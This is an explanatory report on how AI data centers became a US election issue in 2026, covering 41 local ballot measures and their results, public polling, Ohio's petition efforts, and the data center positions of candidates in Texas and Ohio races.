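# AI and data centers on the ballot in the November 2026 US midterm elections

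## How data centers and AI became election issues

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Two years earlier, few people had heard of a data center, the Associated Press reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026).

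### What a data center is, and how large

A data center holds computer servers and the storage, networking, power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Banks, hospitals and websites have relied on data centers for decades. The warehouse-sized ones are called "hyperscale", and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the usual explanation for the recent rush to build them, which is growing demand for storage and computing power, particularly for AI.

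AI companies need that computing power both to train models and to run them. Training a model means running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months over enormous amounts of text and other data. Each question a user asks the finished model then takes more computation, so a popular product needs large numbers of chips for as long as people use it. Levy dates the building boom from the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Five companies (Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft) expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026. Their search for large tracts of land has taken them into farming and ranching country, where conservative landowners and left-leaning environmental groups have found themselves on the same side.

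The industry measures a data center by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average, so 25 MW would run about 20,000 homes, as many as in a city of some 50,000 people. A campus of 1,000 MW would run more than 800,000 homes, as many as in a metropolitan area of about two million people. Homes use far more power on a hot afternoon than at four in the morning, while a data center's draw is much steadier. Several of the Ohio measures used 25 MW as a cutoff. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that many developers who want to train or run AI are looking for sites above that size, so a ban starting at 25 MW would exempt an ordinary company's server building but cover much of what the AI industry wants to build.

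Virginia has the most data centers, more than 550 by MultiState's count. Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, has around 200.

### Who says yes or no to one

Local governments, electric utilities and state agencies each approve different parts of a data center project. The developer usually starts with land, and if the local zoning code reserves that land for farms or houses, the developer asks for a rezoning. A planning or zoning board reviews the request, and the city council, county council or township board votes on it. The same council may also offer tax breaks. The electric utility has to agree to connect the site, and in most states a public commission sets the utility's rates and can decide who pays for new lines and power plants. Some states have begun to use large-load tariffs, which are special rates that make very big customers pay for expanding the grid. State agencies issue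 other permits. In New Mexico, Levy reports that an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells to supply Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building near the Mexican border.

Voters mostly influence the first part of this chain, which runs through the town or county, and they have a few ways to do so.

An **initiative** is a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. A **referendum** is a vote on whether to keep or reject something a council or legislature has already done; MultiState describes it as a veto by the people. When a council itself puts a question on the ballot, Ballotpedia calls it a referral. An **advisory question** records what voters think but is not binding. A **moratorium** is a temporary halt on approving or building data centers, usually to give officials time to write rules. **Preemption**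 occurs when a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one, as when a state forbids its towns to regulate something. South Dakota's legislature did the opposite in 2026. After considering a statewide moratorium, it barred the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centers.

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural residential land for data center development, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). A developer had proposed a $6 billion data center there. To force a referendum, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35 percent of the number of people who had voted in the last governor's race. They filed 1,529 in March, and the rezonings went on the November ballot.

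Many petitions never reach a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center could not be put to a referendum. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, opponents got what they wanted when the council repealed the disputed ordinance rather than wait for a vote. The towns that did vote in November were therefore not a random sample of American towns. In each one, either residents, usually opponents, had forced a vote or the council had chosen to hold one.

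### From Virginia to Monterey Park

Data centers first figured in statewide races in November 2025. In Virginia, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" toward the power grid. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey while backing, among other things, legislation to make data centers help fund grid improvements. In Georgia, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates, after Hubbard complained that big technology companies were getting better deals on electricity than residents. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, read the three results as an early sign of an issue for 2026, but acknowledged that no exit poll had yet tied anyone's vote to data centers. That evidence matters because all three campaigns were also about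 the price of electricity, and voters angry about their power bills could have backed these candidates without having an opinion on AI.

Communities voted on data centers themselves in the spring of 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city near Milwaukee, voted 2,710 to 1,371 (66 percent) to require voter approval for large tax incremental districts, in which a city puts growth in property-tax revenue toward the costs of developing the area. The rule covers districts with a starting value of $10 million or more or project costs above $10 million. Krawczyk (2026), in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, explains that the measure was a response to a $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle project in the city, but came too late to affect it because construction had already started. That same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, ousted the incumbents on their city council, largely because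 the council had approved a $6 billion data center, according to Krawczyk. Both cities are in counties that vote Republican. Also that week, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis council member who had supported a data center, and left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers".

At least 11 state legislatures were also considering a pause on new data center construction that April. Maine's got furthest, passing a bill to halt construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. Mills wrote in her veto message that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates elsewhere, but she objected that the bill did not exempt a project on the site of a former paper mill. When the mill closed in 2023, a town of fewer than 5,000 people lost hundreds of jobs and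 more than $1 million in tax revenue. Nobody showed up to speak for or against the project when it came up for a local vote, and the local authorities approved it unanimously. According to MultiState, campaigners around the country turned to the ballot after the veto, since an initiative can pass without the approval of a legislature or governor.

In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people just outside Los Angeles, became the first in California to ban data centers permanently. An early count had 86 percent in favor (Baustin 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The developer had already abandoned the proposal that started the uproar, so residents were voting to block future projects. Bonatesta counts six local votes on data centers in 2026 before November 3, including those in Port Washington and Monterey Park, and voters backed limits in all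 six.

The largest effort of the spring missed the 2026 ballot. Ohio Residents for Responsible Development wanted to amend the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 MW, and needed about 413,500 signatures by July 1. The group is now aiming for 2027. Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November has made that harder, because Ohio sets the signature requirement as a share of the votes cast for governor.

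By late summer, governors who had courted data centers were changing course. In July, Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, ordered a one-year halt on new hyperscale data centers, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had called his state the epicenter of AI development, promised to end a tax break worth more than a billion dollars a year.

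### What people say when pollsters ask

Most Americans do not want a data center near them. How large the majority is depends on the question.

The most cited figure comes from Gallup (2026), which asked between March 2 and 18 whether respondents would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Techstrong IT gives the sample as 1,000 adults. Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48 percent of all respondents who were strongly opposed, while only 7 percent were strongly in favor. Adding up the party figures puts opposition at about 75 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans.

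Gallup asked about data centers with the same wording it has long used for nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that opposition has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also covers a follow-up web survey in April, in which half of data center opponents mentioned the resources the centers use, with water and energy at 18 percent each. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

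Ohio has the best state-level polling series, from Bowling Green State University. *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines* (Alexander, Miller and colleagues, 2026), conducted between April 7 and 14, reports that 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new data centers "until more information can be gathered about their effects" (42 percent strongly), 17 percent were against and 12 percent were not sure. A pause to gather information is easier to support than a permanent ban, so the result shouldn't be read as 71 percent of Ohioans wanting no more data centers. In the same survey, 62 percent opposed building one in their own community, 47 percent opposed building elsewhere in Ohio, and 42 percent opposed building in the country overall.

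Opposition weakens with distance, but by the fall it had risen by a similar amount at every distance. In Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) of September 1–10, 78 percent favored the temporary ban, 75 percent opposed a local data center, 63 percent opposed building them in Ohio more generally and 55 percent opposed building them in the United States at all. The poll sampled likely voters in September and registered voters in April, which may explain some of the rise but probably not most of it, because national polls moved the same way. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) put support for building data centers across the country at 65 percent in March 2025, 45 percent that December and about 36 percent in April 2026. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share opposed to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent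 in January to half in October.

Other surveys on local data center construction found opposition both above and below Gallup's figure. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covers August 28–31, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* came out on November 23. The election-day exit polls by NBC News and CBS News both found 76 percent opposed, but they surveyed people who had voted, not all adults.

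Few opponents of data centers live near one. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 23 percent of Americans thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8 percent who were sure. Most of the opposition comes from what people expect after reading or hearing about data centers, rather than from living near one. Many people also see economic benefits. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January, more rated data centers' economic effects as mostly positive than as mostly negative. Opinion has soured since, and this report has no later Pew figure on economic effects, but a person can believe that a data center brings jobs and still not want one nearby.

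### Washington's part, and the wider election

By November, federal law covered little of the dispute over data centers. General pollution law applied to them as it would to any large industrial site, but no federal statute determined whether a town had to accept one. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in March to stop new AI data centers until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment, but it had not become law. At President Trump's urging, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon had pledged to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects require, so that local customers would not have to. The administration was also trying to speed up construction by helping companies connect data centers to power plants and high-voltage lines. That left states and towns to settle most of the arguments, as the Republican strategist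 Karl Rove told insurers in remarks reported on election day in *Data Centers, AI Become Local Political Issues Without Federal Regs* (Hemenway, 2026).

In the same election that decided the local measures, Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They also gained a net 262 state legislative seats by Bonatesta's count on November 5, with some races still open, and will hold at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers, a majority they lost in the 2010 elections. Voters had been unhappy for months about prices and the war with Iran. In Bowling Green's national survey of 1,200 likely voters, taken from August 25 to September 1, 67 percent opposed Trump's policies on inflation, 65 percent opposed those on the war, and 63 percent thought the economy had got worse over the past year. The president's party almost always loses seats in a midterm, so Democrats could have expected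 to do well even if data centers had not been on the ballot.

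## What the 41 local measures asked and how people voted

Twenty-eight of the 41 local measures asked voters to restrict data centers or object to them, and 13 asked voters to allow or endorse them. Voters passed 27 of the 28 and defeated all 13, so 13 of the 14 measures that failed were losses for data centers. In Joliet, Illinois, for example, nearly 80 percent of voters said no to an advisory question on whether the city council should approve data centers for AI, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026).

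The table sorts the measures by type, following Bonatesta's count for Ballotpedia.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine 3 | Approved |
| Establish zoning rules | 2 | Ohio 2 | Approved |
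| Require voter approval for certain developments | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois 2 | Approved |
| Require extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota 1 | Defeated |
| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Rezone land for a data center | 4 | Ohio 4 | Defeated |
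| Allow data centers in a particular area | 1 | Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio 1 | Defeated |

Ohio had 21 of the measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. Six other states had one each. California's measure was in Alhambra, a Los Angeles suburb next to Monterey Park.

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. The side that wanted limits won 31 of the other 32. Only 17 of the 41 were bans, and 12 of those were partial. Ballotpedia uses "partial ban" both for rules that bar only large data centers and for rules that bar nearly all data centers, with a few narrow exceptions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) says that everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. This overstates the result,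 because some measures were only advisory and others set conditions that a developer could still meet.

### Five of the measures

**Grove City, Ohio.** The developer Headwaters wants to build a campus of at least six warehouses full of servers in this Columbus suburb, according to *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* (Geniusz, 2026). Issue 28, a citizens' initiative, amended the city charter, which is roughly a city's constitution. The amendment requires a citywide vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, more than 20 MW of electricity, or more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. It also sets enforceable standards for a project's impact on the community.

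Twenty megawatts would power about 17,000 homes, and 500,000 gallons is about what 6,000 people use at home in a day. The kind of campus Headwaters has in mind would almost certainly need a vote. But so might a large housing subdivision or a distribution warehouse, because either can cover more than 50 acres. Opponents argued that the amendment could hold back growth unrelated to data centers, and the land threshold makes that a reasonable worry. Voters approved Issue 28 anyway, Geniusz (2026) reported in *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments*. A developer can still build a data center by winning a citywide vote.

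**Wilmington, Ohio.** The council had rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a $6 billion data center. Each parcel had its own ballot question, which asked whether to uphold the change. Roughly 80 percent of voters rejected all four rezonings, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. This one dispute accounted for four of the data center side's 13 defeats.

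**Janesville, Wisconsin.** The initiative requires voter approval before the city can lease, sell, transfer or approve development of the former General Motors plant site for a project costing more than $450 million. A developer's plan to build a data center there had already failed by the time people voted. Unofficial results show 62.82 percent in favor (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

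Supporters wanted more control over a site that matters a great deal to the city, and many felt officials had been slow to respond to their concerns about the failed project. Business groups campaigned against the initiative, pointing out that the land already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup and that companies can invest elsewhere if a referendum makes approval uncertain. They had also warned that referendum requirements like those in Janesville and Port Washington could hinder housing and factories. That objection is weaker in Janesville, where few housing developments would reach the $450 million threshold, than in Port Washington, where the threshold is $10 million. But a large factory could cost $450 million, and the Janesville measure would apply to it too.

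**Boulder City, Nevada.** Question 1, which the city put on the ballot, asked whether to add data centers to the permitted uses of the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Voters rejected it. Ballotpedia's summary names no developer, so the vote was on allowing data centers in the area generally. Boulder City consulted voters first, whereas in Wilmington the council rezoned and residents then forced a vote.

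**Harwood, North Dakota.** Harwood is a town of about 940 people near Fargo. In September 2025, its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data center. Construction was under way two months before the vote, when KFGO published *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026).

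The charter amendment on the November ballot would have applied to future large developments, not to that project. It would have required them to go through an independent professional review, disclose more information to the public and face at least one public hearing. The city would also have needed written findings, backed by "substantial" evidence, before approving a project. Voters defeated the amendment 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

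Several headlines described this as a vote for data centers, including the one on *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, objected to treating it as a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who had pushed for the amendment blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, Minot Daily News, 2026). The mayor has a point, because the amendment also covered other large industrial projects, and someone could dislike data centers and still think the new procedure was too much. But it lost by three to one in a town where a data center was going up. If most residents had been as angry about theirs as people in Wilmington were, the amendment would probably have done better.

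### How lopsided the votes were

The next table gives vote shares for 15 of the measures, as reported by local outlets and Ballotpedia. Where a measure asked voters to allow or support data centers, the figure is the share who voted no. The Trenton figure comes from *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026).

| Place | Question | Share for limits | Source |
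|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Require financial guarantees | Over 87% | The Highland County Press |
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Support data centers (advisory) | 83% | Miller |
| Trenton, Ohio | Limit new data centers to 25 MW | 80% | Knobel |
| Wilmington, Ohio (four measures) | Uphold rezonings | About 80% | The Highland County Press |
| Joliet, Illinois | Approve data centers (advisory) | Nearly 80% | Miller |
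| Bloomington, Illinois | Halt hyperscale data centers (advisory) | 77.5% | Miller |
| Granite City, Nameoki and Venice townships, Illinois | Support data centers (advisory) | At least 74% each | Miller |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | About 67% | The Highland County Press |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval | 63% | Schulz |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review | 24% | Greenwood |

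Apart from Harwood, the closest of these votes was in Janesville, where the winning side led by almost 26 percentage points. The figures come from unofficial counts in the days after the election. Certification often changes totals slightly as officials add late ballots and correct errors, but it very rarely shifts a margin by anywhere near 26 points.

Local circumstances seem to have mattered at least as much as how strict a measure was. Perry's measure allows data centers but requires a developer that wants certain tax breaks to take out a bond, which works somewhat like an insurance policy, to back up its promises of local tax revenue. It won a larger majority than Piqua's outright ban. But Trenton's ban on large data centers did nearly as well as Perry's measure, and Harwood's review requirement, one of the mildest measures, lost badly.

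### Why so many were in Ohio

Part of the reason is that companies want to build in Ohio. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the state ranks fifth in data center projects and that companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure there by 2030. But companies' interest can't be the whole explanation, because Virginia has more than twice as many data centers and had none of the 41 measures. Ohio's constitution gives residents of every city and village the powers of initiative and referendum, while most Virginians have no comparable way to put a local ordinance to a vote.

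Some of the proposed projects in Ohio were also very large for their locations. In June, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas power plant, enough to power about 125,000 homes, outside Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people. The plant would supply a data center on the land next door. Trenton's measure was aimed at an 18-building Amazon campus. In Piqua, where the city commission had approved a Meta data center a year earlier, voters banned data centers and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, on the same day.

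In March, volunteers from Brown and Adams counties, two rural counties in southwest Ohio, proposed the state constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW. According to The Highland County Press, nine communities passed local initiatives modeled on the amendment. Two townships in Adams County, Monroe and Sprigg, instead established zoning rules to protect farmland, so a developer there will now need land with suitable zoning before it can build.

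The statewide effort got through its first legal steps quickly. The attorney general's office certified the petition's title and summary on March 26, ten days after receiving it (*Title and Summary Certified*, 2026). Certification means only that the summary describes the amendment fairly. A week later, the Ohio Ballot Board decided unanimously that the proposal was a single measure. If the board had split it in two, organizers would have needed at least twice as many signatures, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

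The volunteers then had about three months to collect roughly 413,500 signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties. Conserve Ohio, the campaign's sponsor, had 76,626 when it gave up on the 2026 ballot, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). That was less than a fifth of the requirement, even before subtracting any invalid signatures. The group called July 1 its "best case scenario" and promised to keep gathering signatures, Henry reported in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*.

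The missed deadline is weak evidence of how Ohioans would have voted, since large majorities in Bowling Green State University's polls favored at least a temporary ban. The obstacle was the number of signatures required. Local measures were much more practical for an unpaid campaign. Wilmington's referendum needed 1,122 valid signatures, which a group of neighbors can collect in a few weekends, while the amendment needed more than 4,000 a day for those three months.

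After the election, Conserve Ohio asked its supporters to press the legislature for a 12-month statewide moratorium before the end of the year. Local officials had already imposed many moratoriums without a public vote. Rogelberg puts the number in Ohio at 125, compared with 18 communities that voted in November, so the ballot measures were a fairly small part of the state's resistance to data centers, though the most visible one.

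### Why published counts differ

Counts of the restrictions that voters backed run from just under 40 to 46, mostly because they cover different periods or count differently.

The figure of 46 includes votes held earlier in the year. By November 13, voters had decided 47 data center measures in 2026 and favored limits in 46 of them, with four more votes due in December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Six of the 47 were held before November 3, and all six went against data centers, which leaves 40 of 41. Counting Wilmington's four referendums as one vote would reduce the 41 measures to 38, which may explain reports of "nearly 40" measures, such as Mahoney's.

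Fortune's count of 45, quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), is harder to explain. It matches neither Ballotpedia's total for the day nor its total for the year, and Fortune had used 41 three days earlier. The subheading on Schulz's article gives 41 as the number of measures that passed, but 41 were on the ballot and 27 passed.

Sources also differ on the number of states. *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026), published two weeks before the election, gave eight states where others gave ten. Its summary describes measures to impose bans or restrictions, which eight of the ten states had. In the other two, Nevada and New Jersey, voters were asked only whether to allow or support data centers. This probably explains the count of eight, although the 41 measures cited in the same sentence include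 those in Nevada and New Jersey.

The number of full bans in Ohio depends on how the measures are classified. Ballotpedia counts three, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names five places that approved outright bans: Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana. At least one of the five looks doubtful, because WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026) describes Upper Sandusky's measure as a limit on size. Another could be a near-total ban with a narrow exception, which a reporter would call a ban and Ballotpedia would call partial. Reporters also use the word "ban" loosely. Nissley's headline, *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026), refers to the same measure that Knobel's headline describes as a limit of 25 MW. Ohio's total of 11 full and partial bans doesn't depend on how these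 measures are divided between the two categories.

Reports differ on what the vote in Ashville, Ohio, decided. Rogelberg wrote that residents voted to block a data center campus already under construction. According to Ballotpedia, the referendum was on a village resolution that set out terms for negotiating with the developer, EdgeConneX. Rejecting those terms removes the village's agreed basis for the talks but does not require the company to stop building.

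### Why 40 of 41 does not measure national opinion

A town that is content with its data center has no reason to hold a referendum on it. In the towns that voted, someone had usually proposed a data center, or residents feared that someone would. Enough residents then had to organize against it, state law had to let them force a vote, and their petition had to survive any legal challenge. More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than elected officials, according to Mahoney.

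In Bloomington, Illinois, the question reached the ballot because opposition to data centers was already strong there. In May the city council paused large data centers for six months. A month later, more than 100 township residents voted unanimously to put a question on the November ballot about making the pause permanent. Other voters were free to disagree in November, and 22.5 percent did.

The count also weights every measure equally, so Harwood's 430 voters count as much as Joliet, a city of about 150,000 people. Wilmington counts four times because it had four measures.

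How much the filtering changed the result is harder to say, because opponents could win on 40 of 41 measures whether the country is strongly opposed to data centers or almost evenly split. If 72 percent of voters in the average American town would side against data centers, and towns' shares follow a bell curve with about two thirds of them within ten points of that average, fewer than 2 towns in 100 would have a majority on the other side. Opponents would then win in 40 or 41 of 41 randomly chosen towns about nine times in ten. The likely score would be the same if the average town were at 55 percent but the towns that hold votes were about 17 points more hostile than average.

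Most of the vote shares in the table fall between 74 and 83 percent. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) reports that in a national Quinnipiac poll in September, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March. The towns that voted were therefore more opposed to data centers than the country as a whole, though perhaps not by much. The comparison is rough, because the poll was about a hypothetical data center while the ballots were about particular rules and parcels of land, and the table covers only 15 of the 41 measures. The polls remain better evidence of national opinion, since they also include people in places where nobody started a petition.

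## Candidates who campaigned on data centers

Texas, Georgia and South Carolina had none of the 41 local measures, but data centers featured in major races in all three. Campaigns across the country spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The total, from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, includes ads that were mostly about something else. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on anti-data center advertising. That is about half of what AdImpact's figures imply for Democrats, probably because many of the ads mentioned data centers only in passing.

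### Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, was running for a fourth term against Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin. Hinojosa wanted Abbott to halt new data centers immediately by executive order until the legislature could meet and write protections for residents. She also blamed him for the boom. According to her campaign's *Data Centers*, Abbott invited the industry in when he signed a 2015 law giving hyperscale data centers 20-year tax breaks.

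On August 3, Abbott announced his own pause, under which Texas regulators were to audit proposed data centers before letting them connect to the state's main grid (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The pause did not cover data centers that generate their own power on site, or places such as El Paso that are not on that grid. Hinojosa replied that the pause "could be for one day", and her campaign predicted that Abbott would lift it on November 4. But developers were still dealing with the suspension on November 5, according to *AI Data Center Boom Set for Upheaval After US Election Rout* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, 2026).

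Hinojosa won with 52.8 percent of the vote to Abbott's 45.7 percent, and will be the first Democratic governor of Texas in more than three decades. Her plan for a moratorium is less clear now than it seemed in the summer, because she framed it as a demand on Abbott. The legislature's regular session opens on January 12, 2027, a week before she takes office, so a halt that lasted only until lawmakers could meet would end before she could order it. Doan and colleagues report that she vowed to stop approvals until "a legislative session that puts Texans first", which probably means she wants the halt to last until the legislature has passed new rules.

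Three other Democrats running statewide in Texas backed a moratorium in July, and all three won. Vikki Goodwin beat Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick by 51.7 to 45.6 percent. Sarah Eckhardt beat Don Huffines by 51.3 to 46.2 percent in the race for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Clayton Tucker, who kept hearing from ranchers during his campaign that they feared for their water, became the first Democrat since 1986 to win the office of agriculture commissioner, which has no power to approve or block a data center. Goodwin's win probably matters most for data centers, since the lieutenant governor presides over the state Senate and has a lot of control over which bills come to a vote.

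Sid Miller, the Republican whom Tucker will replace, also called for a temporary moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, citing their use of power, water and land, according to Texas Scorecard's *Ag Commissioner Miller Calls for Data Center Pause*. When Abbott announced his audit, Miller welcomed the scrutiny but called the directive "all hat and no cattle" unless the legislature acted.

In the US Senate race, James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, took a milder position than Hinojosa and won by a larger margin. His July plan would repeal the state sales-tax exemption for data centers, which a US senator cannot do because only the Texas legislature has that power. The exemption will cost Texas an estimated $3.2 billion over two years. The plan would also make large power users pay for their own grid connections, require cooling systems that reuse their water, and let communities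 approve or reject projects. Talarico did not call for a moratorium and said he wanted to balance welcoming investment with protecting working people, according to KSAT's *James Talarico calls for tighter regulations on data center development* (2026). Apart from the tax repeal, much of the plan resembled what Abbott had already proposed, as the Washington Examiner's *James Talarico demands locals be given power over data centers* pointed out.

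Talarico's opponent, the Republican attorney general Ken Paxton, said little about data centers until late August. He then promised to ban Chinese technology from American data centers and to make companies criminally liable if their data centers power chatbots that endanger children. He also backed Abbott's state-level program, including repeal of the tax exemption that Paxton had voted for as a state senator in 2013, and said he would support a ban on AI data centers in rural Texas.

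By then the two candidates agreed on taxes, water and who should pay for power lines, and they argued mostly about each other's motives. Talarico said Paxton had taken nearly half a million dollars from the industry. He also pointed to Hood County, a rural county southwest of Fort Worth where developers had proposed eight data centers. Officials there had asked the attorney general's office in February whether they could impose a moratorium, and still had no answer six months later. Paxton responded that Talarico's side had accepted millions from donors with ties to data centers. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an outspoken advocate of building more data centers, had given $10 million to a super PAC supporting Talarico, according to The Texas Tribune. Talarico won 55.1 to 43.0 percent.

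### Ohio

Sherrod Brown lost his US Senate seat in 2024 and ran in 2026 for Ohio's other seat, which Jon Husted, a Republican, held by appointment. As lieutenant governor, Husted had recruited data centers to the state. In July, Brown released an ad calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accusing him of cutting "sweetheart tax deals" while residents' electricity bills soared. According to a later ad, one of the largest data centers in the world was going up in Wood County, in northwest Ohio, because Husted had given away $2.5 billion.

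Signal Ohio noted that Brown did not say in the first ad what he would do instead. In an interview a couple of weeks earlier, he had said that Ohio should end its tax break for data centers. The tax break cost the state $1.6 billion in 2025, compared with an official estimate of $135 million. As with Talarico's proposal in Texas, the state legislature would make that decision.

Brown was a longtime ally of organized labor, but his attacks on data centers put him at odds with the construction unions, whose members build them. The president of the Cleveland Building Trades Council, which endorsed Husted, testified to state legislators that the projects meant hundreds of jobs that could support a family. Brown's record was also friendlier to data centers than his ads suggested. A decade earlier, he had celebrated Amazon's investments in central Ohio, according to *Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates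 recalibrate their stances on data centers* (Donaldson, 2026).

Husted's campaign first answered that communities should decide for themselves, and that many welcomed the tax revenue and construction jobs. It also noted that he had stood beside President Trump at a White House event on making data center companies pay for their own power. In late July, Husted himself said the state should stop awarding the tax break he had once backed, and he said of the companies, "They've earned that backlash." He thought the federal government should have little role in regulating data centers, but he sponsored an unsuccessful bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need.

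In August, the campaign arm of Senate Republicans told AI companies in a one-page memo that data centers, more than any other issue, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in Ohio's Senate race, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The committee wanted to alarm the industry, so the memo is better evidence of what Republican strategists feared than of how Ohioans were choosing a candidate. Brown won 50.2 to 44.9 percent and will serve the rest of the term that JD Vance left to become vice president.

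In Ohio's governor's race, both nominees promised to stop new data centers until developers met certain conditions. Amy Acton, a Democrat and former state health director, said on July 27 that she would "support a conditional moratorium". Developers would have to cover all of their utility costs, build only with union labor, operate openly, follow state environmental standards, support local needs and bring jobs to former industrial areas. She also promised to end the nondisclosure agreements that keep residents from learning which company is behind a project. Signal Ohio took this to mean that the state would refuse new data centers by default and make exceptions for developers who met her terms.

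Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee, announced his plan about ten days later. According to Skolnick (2026), in *Ramaswamy, Acton take stances on data centers*, he promised to sign an executive order on his first day in office halting approvals of new projects until he had three guarantees. Families living near a data center would get free electricity, the developer would pay its full property taxes, and the project would meet strict air and water standards. The free electricity guarantee is arguably tougher on developers than anything in Acton's plan, which would make them pay their own power costs but not their neighbors' bills. Ramaswamy's plan has no equivalent to Acton's union labor requirement.

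Neither campaign acknowledged that the two candidates' plans were similar. Ramaswamy's spokesman said that Acton had spent "months in hiding" and then repeated Ramaswamy's ideas, WYSU (2026) reported. Acton's campaign called Ramaswamy's plan a scam meant to distract from his support for data centers and his personal investments in them. The building trades unions' statewide political organization had endorsed Ramaswamy, as had the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which has advocated for data centers in the state.

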